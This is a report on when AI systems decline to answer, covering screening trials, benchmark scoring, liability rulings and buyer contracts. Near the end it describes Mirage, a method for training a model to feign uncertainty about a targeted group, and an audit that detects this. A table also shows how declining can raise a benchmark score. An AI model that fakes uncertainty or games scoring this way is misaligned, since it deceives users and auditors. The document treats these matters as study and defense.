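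PRAIM did not measure how much work the AI saved, because it recorded reading times only in the AI viewer. Radiologists using it spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. In a hypothetical calculation, Eisemann and colleagues removed all scans tagged normal from the radiologists' workload. This reduced the number of scans to read by 56.7%, and detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI. But because the removed scans are quicker to read, they make up only about 43% of the reading time at those averages.

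Radiologists still found some cancers in scans the AI had tagged normal. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891 such scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, where nobody saw the tag, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and the groups may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if radiologists look less carefully at scans already marked normal. If they do, human review is a weaker check on the AI's confident answers than it seems.

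### Choosing between the AI and the clinician

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that uses a simple form of learning to defer for medical scans. It is designed to work with an existing diagnostic AI that a hospital cannot modify. CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. From these it estimates, for each score, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. It then uses that estimate to decide whether to accept the AI's answer on a new case or hand the scan to the clinician.

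Researchers tested CoDoC on past scans from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers usually assess each scan, with a third if necessary.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if necessary | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set for more cancers found | 71.0% | 95.1% |

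With the first setting, CoDoC matched the usual procedure in detecting cancers, gave fewer false alarms, and needed 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the rates in the table work out to about a fifth. The second setting found more cancers but gave roughly 18 additional false alarms for each extra cancer.

Deferral did not always help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for tuberculosis with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital can check whether deferral would help before it buys a system, but it needs past cases with both a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis.

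Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC's medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians in the data had made their decisions about the scans during routine work, without knowing that a system would later defer some of those scans to them.

### Reporting only the normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist's review. It gained European certification in 2022 to do this when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and it leaves all others to a radiologist.

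Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients and published the results in 2023. It classified 130 of them as normal, a coverage of 8.5%, but 10 of those were abnormal, so its selective risk was nearly 8%. Only one of the ten had a critical abnormality, and radiologists had missed 28% of all the abnormal X-rays in their original reports. Most of these patients were ill, so there were few normal X-rays to report. Coverage would presumably be higher at a clinic where most people are healthy.

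### Who takes the declined cases?

When a chatbot says "I don't know", users usually have to look for the answer themselves. In PRAIM, two radiologists were going to read each scan anyway, so the AI's abstentions added no work. In Thailand, an abstention meant an appointment for a patient whose photograph a specialist could have assessed remotely. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes, or 2.7 million patients, each year. If a fifth of them had ungradable images, each of the country's 200 specialists would have had about 2,700 appointments a year on top of those for patients with signs of disease.

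As such a queue grows, each further abstention does more harm because it delays patients who are already waiting. A threshold chosen from accuracy figures doesn't reflect this harm. A programme can set a minimum coverage to match the number of appointments available, or find a faster way to handle declined cases, as Google did.

Radiologists may also read the declined cases less accurately than the figures imply. Both Leibig and colleagues and Dvijotham and colleagues used decisions that radiologists had made when difficult scans were mixed with easy ones. In PRAIM's AI group, the scans without a normal tag contained 15.7 cancers per thousand, compared with 6.4 among all scans. A radiologist who read only the untagged scans would see cancer more than twice as often, with fewer easy scans in between. That could make the radiologist more alert or more tired, and PRAIM's results can't show which,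 because its radiologists read every scan.

### Who counts the errors, and who sets the rules?

Screening programmes keep records that chatbot companies usually lack. In the illustrative model of a chatbot company, the company guesses because its errors are unlikely to be traced back to it. Errors in breast screening are more likely to be traced, since further tests expose a false alarm within weeks. A missed cancer may take years to appear, but a programme that sees the same women again can trace it to the earlier scan.

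In Thailand, however, the researchers learned about patients' wasted journeys by visiting the clinics. Specialists checked every image, so the trial could count wrong grades, but accuracy measures such as sensitivity do not count these trips.

The buyers are also better placed than chatbot users, because a screening programme can compare several pairs of thresholds, as in the table from Leibig and colleagues, and choose how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found. But the professionals who use the system every day can dislike a non-answer as much as anyone. One of the Thai nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors "don't believe us." Some of the nurses had hoped the program would support their own readings in front of doctors, but an "ungradable" result gave them no such support.

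In PRAIM, some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for scans on which the AI had given an answer. They preferred their usual software for the rest because it had a better zoom and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. Even so, a company that judged its product by usage would have seen lower usage on scans where the AI abstained.

Regulation did not prevent the problems in Thailand either. Google's program already had the European safety certification that Thailand accepts. According to MIT Technology Review, such approvals in Europe and the United States focused on accuracy and did not require a system to improve patients' outcomes. The United States first cleared an AI to detect diabetic retinopathy in 2018, after a trial with 900 patients in which its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician. If such figures cover only the images a program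 grades, its maker can improve the figures by having the program decline difficult images. A regulator therefore also needs to know how many cases a system declines and what happens to those patients.

A threshold that works at approval may need to change later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, evaluated another Google system on British mammograms. The system did well on 115,973 past scans. But when the researchers ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

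## What would make it pay to ship a system that abstains?

Most chatbot users, unlike breast-screening programmes, can't trace errors or choose their own thresholds. In the illustrative model of a chatbot company, guessing pays because a wrong answer costs the company too little compared with a non-answer. Test designers, courts and large customers can penalise wrong answers more heavily, and the company can make its non-answers more useful.

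### Scoring that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, an overall score out of 100. AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, supplies up to 15 of those points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Five points can matter, since Mistral Large 4 scored only 26.0 overall in early November (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% and gets 4.8 of the five points, while Claude Fable 5.2, at about 57%, gets 2.1. Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon still earns more of the 15 points if it answers more than about 52% correctly.

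But the formula has a flaw. The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so each additional right answer makes the remaining errors count for more. The first row of this table is roughly Fable's result on 100 questions, and the other rows show what would happen if Fable behaved differently.

| Behaviour | Right / wrong / declined | Accuracy points (of 10) | Hallucination points (of 5) | Total |
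|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 79 / 12 / 9 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Declines the 12 it got wrong | 79 / 0 / 21 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 12.9 |
| Answers the other nine, five of them correctly | 84 / 16 / 0 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Answers five more, all correctly | 84 / 12 / 4 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 9.7 |

The index strongly discourages guessing, but in the last row the model loses points by answering five more questions correctly. The benchmark's own net score, right answers minus wrong ones, doesn't have this problem.

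Most of the other 85 points come from tests that count right answers or completed tasks. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has the model state its confidence, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right. AutomationBench-AA, which tests AI agents on office software, does penalise some mistakes, because an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. If an agent has completed 60% of a task and the last step will either finish it or break something, it should stop and keep its partial credit unless its chance of success is above 60%. An agent that has completed none of the task has no credit to lose, so the penalty gives it no reason to stop.

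Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, outside the index. A single material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, but the model also fails if it omits anything the marking scheme requires. Guessing a required fact is therefore still better than leaving it blank, and the rule only discourages inventing things that nobody asked for. Even in a specialised index for finance, avoiding fabricated figures and citations counts for only 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *能力指数の方法論* ("Capability index methodology").

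Developers can also penalise errors in their own reports. Kalai and colleagues take their example of a net score from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document Anthropic released with the model. That score uses the same penalty as AA-Omniscience. They consider this penalty arguably better than none. A system card probably puts less pressure on a company than a public ranking does, because the company chooses which results to emphasise.

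Open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, do not seem to have spread far since Kalai and colleagues argued for them in *Nature* in April 2026. Artificial Analysis mentions no stated penalty in the descriptions of its nine tests. In November, Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that judging models on when they decline, as well as on accuracy, was not yet standard across the industry.

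If only one test penalised wrong answers, a developer could train a model to be careful with quiz questions and let it guess elsewhere. That would be harder if the main benchmarks also penalised wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose. The high ranking of Google's cautious Gemini 4 models doesn't show that Google made them cautious because of the five points.

### Liability for false answers

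Courts can make a company pay for errors that its customers would never have noticed or complained about. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

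An award of that size affects a company's threshold only if claims are common. Suppose one unit in the illustrative model is one cent. If the company bears a loss on a tenth of errors, it loses 0.9 cents on the average wrong answer, while users lose 9 cents. Liability would have to add 8.1 cents per wrong answer to raise the company's threshold from 0.32 to 0.87, the level it would choose if it bore the whole loss. At C$812 per claim, about one wrong answer in 10,000 would have to lead to a successful claim. If only one in a million did, the average payment would have to be C$81,000.

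Larger sums are at stake when a false answer damages someone's reputation. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, no cited page connected the publishers to the companies behind the scams, and the first source listed didn't mention the publishers at all.

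German courts had generally held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. It also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue. Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it repeats the prohibited claims.

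Such an order may do little to change a company's general threshold. The fines apply to repeating particular claims about particular companies, so Google can avoid them by blocking those claims. The ruling is also preliminary, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting it. But other German courts have been moving in a similar direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

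The main objection to liability is that companies might withhold true warnings along with false accusations. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that the safest course for Google would be to say nothing negative about any person or company. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam would then get no help. Like the earlier refusals to discuss elections, this kind of abstention would depend on the topic and have little to do with uncertainty.

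The Munich ruling suggests a narrower approach, in which a system withholds only the claims its sources do not support. The court noted that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. Such a system would have left out the invented connection and could still warn people about real scams, but it would repeat a false accusation that appeared in one of its sources.

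### Do disclaimers weaken liability?

A company might prefer to put a general warning on every answer rather than withhold the doubtful ones. The warning costs almost nothing, but it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the United States, a disclaimer may be enough to avoid liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist suspected an error and soon confirmed it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact. The legal scholar Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if such disclaimers are enough, lawsuits of this kind have no future. But he considers the case too weak to settle much, since Walters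 admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

The court also counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination in its favor. That gives companies a legal reason to invest in abstention, though perhaps only as much as their competitors do. Goldman notes that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard a court would judge it by.

Google made a similar argument about disclaimers to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026, according to *Google* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. In September, a federal judge there let part of a lawsuit over AI Overviews go ahead. The plaintiff, former FBI operative James Keene, says Google falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that false claims continued for more than a year after they first appeared.

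The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over invented accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) allowed the case to proceed in July, but only under the state's lenient rules for the first stage of a lawsuit. Google mentioned a disclaimer here too, but for the purposes of its motion accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. Because Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly from 2023 on, the case could show how much a company risks by leaving a known error uncorrected.

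Business losses may lead to larger claims. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing for more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The company says customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely showed that the state's attorney general had sued it. But no American plaintiff had won a case of this kind by November 2025, according to The Daily Record (2025).

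The Munich court was less receptive to the argument that users should check for themselves. It held that the overviews were complete statements with no sign that they might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people had to verify every link. Google repeated the argument after the ruling, saying that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

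TCI Law suggests a prominent warning at the start of each overview might help Google's case, but doubts the small grey note now at the end is enough. A warning on only the doubtful claims would be more useful to readers and require the same estimate of uncertainty as abstention.

### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a warning alone does not make a defective product safe, so disclaimers should be less effective under the directive than in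 the *Walters* case.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only when individuals suffer it:

| False answer | Harm | Within the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a medicine | Physical injury | Possibly |
| Faulty instructions that erase family photographs | Loss of private data | Possibly |
| Wrong rule about airline refunds | Money only | No |
| Invented link between a publisher and a scam | Reputation and sales | No |

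Physical injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, and the directive also covers damage to private property. The first two rows are only "possibly" covered because the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. A chatbot company could argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. Until courts decide this, the directive probably gives a stronger incentive to the maker of an X-ray program than to the maker of a general chatbot. The directive would have covered neither *Moffatt* nor the Munich case.

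### Buyers who pay for fewer errors

A large customer doesn't need to wait for a court, because it can put a price on errors in its contract. Suppose a hospital pays a supplier 1 for each label and nothing for an abstention. The supplier will then label everything. If the hospital checks a random share $s$ of the labels and charges $F$ for each error it finds, labelling a film with a probability $p$ of being right earns the supplier an expected

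$$1 - sF(1-p).$$

This is above zero when $p > 1 - 1/(sF)$. If the hospital checks 5% of the labels and charges 80 for each error it finds, the threshold is 0.75. The supplier will then abstain on the films where a hospital with an error penalty of 3 would want it to.

Suppliers may refuse such large charges, or dispute which labels were wrong. The hospital can reduce the charge by checking more labels. If it checks 20% of them, the same threshold requires a charge of only 20. Charging for errors works best where the correct answer becomes known within a reasonable time, as it does in screening. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that drafts emails, because most emails have no single right wording.

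Some professionals already pay for AI's errors. Voss cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 American court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000. Voss also reports that Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government client for a report that was priced at about AU$440,000 and contained invented references. Judges and opposing lawyers check citations, so these errors are likely to be found. But the companies that made the models did not pay for them. Those companies lose money only if professionals switch to a more careful product or negotiate contracts that pass the loss on.

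Insurance could strengthen or weaken the incentive to abstain. An insurer that paid for AI errors would have a reason to test each system and charge less for one with a low selective risk. If it charged every company the same, companies would have less reason to ship a system that abstains, because the insurer would bear the loss. In July 2026, the trade publication Claims Journal, which covered the Starbuck case in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), carried a headline about insurers' growing interest in excluding AI risks from their policies. A company without cover has more reason to avoid errors, provided that someone can make it pay for them.

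### Better non-answers

A company can also lose less when its system abstains if the system still gives the customer the information it can confirm and a way to find the rest. For example, Air Canada's chatbot could have replied, "There is a discount for bereavement travel. I can't confirm whether you can claim it after your flight. Here is the policy, or I can connect you to an agent."

In the illustrative model, the company loses 0.3 from a bare non-answer. Its threshold is 0.32 when it bears the consequences of a tenth of its errors. If the more helpful reply earned the company 0.3 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.63. The company could make this change without waiting for a court, a regulator or a new benchmark.

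There is little evidence on whether partial answers or offers of help keep users when a system abstains. The short reasons that Nahar and colleagues tested included neither. AVA, the World Bank assistant, offers help when it abstains, but its trial had no comparison group that got a plainer reply. To find out, a company could randomly give some customers a bare "I don't know" and others a partial answer, then compare how many in each group came back.

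Helpful non-answers have their own drawbacks. The part the system presents as known may be wrong, human agents cost money, and a search may return a page that repeats the error. Tests rarely give credit for a good partial answer. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately simplified replies to right, wrong or abstaining, and that it would be desirable for tests to handle qualified answers such as "I would guess".

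In AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week office projects in the Intelligence Index, an agent can abandon a task partway through and explain why, for example because a necessary file is missing. The instructions tell it not to do this to "escape difficulty". This rule is sensible for impossible tasks, but it doesn't cover work that the agent can finish but will probably get wrong.

### Abstaining as a cover for discrimination

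If regulators and buyers reward abstention, a company can turn away customers it doesn't want and call it caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender adjusts its program to be "uncertain" about them, then sends them through a review so slow and demanding that many give up.

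Rabanser and colleagues showed how to do this with a training method they call Mirage. The program trains normally on most cases. For the targeted group, it learns to spread its probabilities almost evenly over the possible labels, with a small advantage $\varepsilon$ for the right one. With $C$ labels, the right label's target is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

and each of the others gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. With two labels and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The program still picks the right label about as often as before, but a threshold of 0.75 would reject nearly everyone in the group.

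| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy for the group, before and after | Average calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home-improvement loan | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9, 2.9 points |
| Estimating age from a photograph | White men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7, 17.3 points |
| Classifying images | Willow trees | 92.0%, 92.2% | 6.6, 18.2 points |

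An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the manipulation. Checking calibration reveals it, because the program is right far more often than its confidence implies. The loan program's average calibration error is still small because the targeted group makes up only about 2% of the data, but at the confidence level where the method put that group, the gap between accuracy and confidence was 11 points.

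The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, looks for such gaps without making the company reveal its model:

1. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers.
2. The company commits to one model in encrypted form, so that it cannot swap in another during the audit.
3. The company runs the model on the cases and proves that the confidence scores really came from it.
4. The procedure groups the cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
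5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

The audit relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Proving that the scores came from the model is not enough, because the false uncertainty can be built into the model, so the audit also needs the calibration test to detect it.

The proofs took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan program, or about seven minutes for a thousand cases. They took 333 seconds per case for the much larger model that estimated ages, or nearly four days for a thousand. Auditing a large language model this way would presumably be much harder still.

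The audit can also miss the manipulation if the test cases include too few people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, since a lender acting in good faith can have a badly calibrated program. A lender could also pass with a perfectly calibrated program and still give some uncertain applicants a quick decision while leaving others waiting for weeks, so an auditor would also have to compare what happens to applicants after the program declines to decide.
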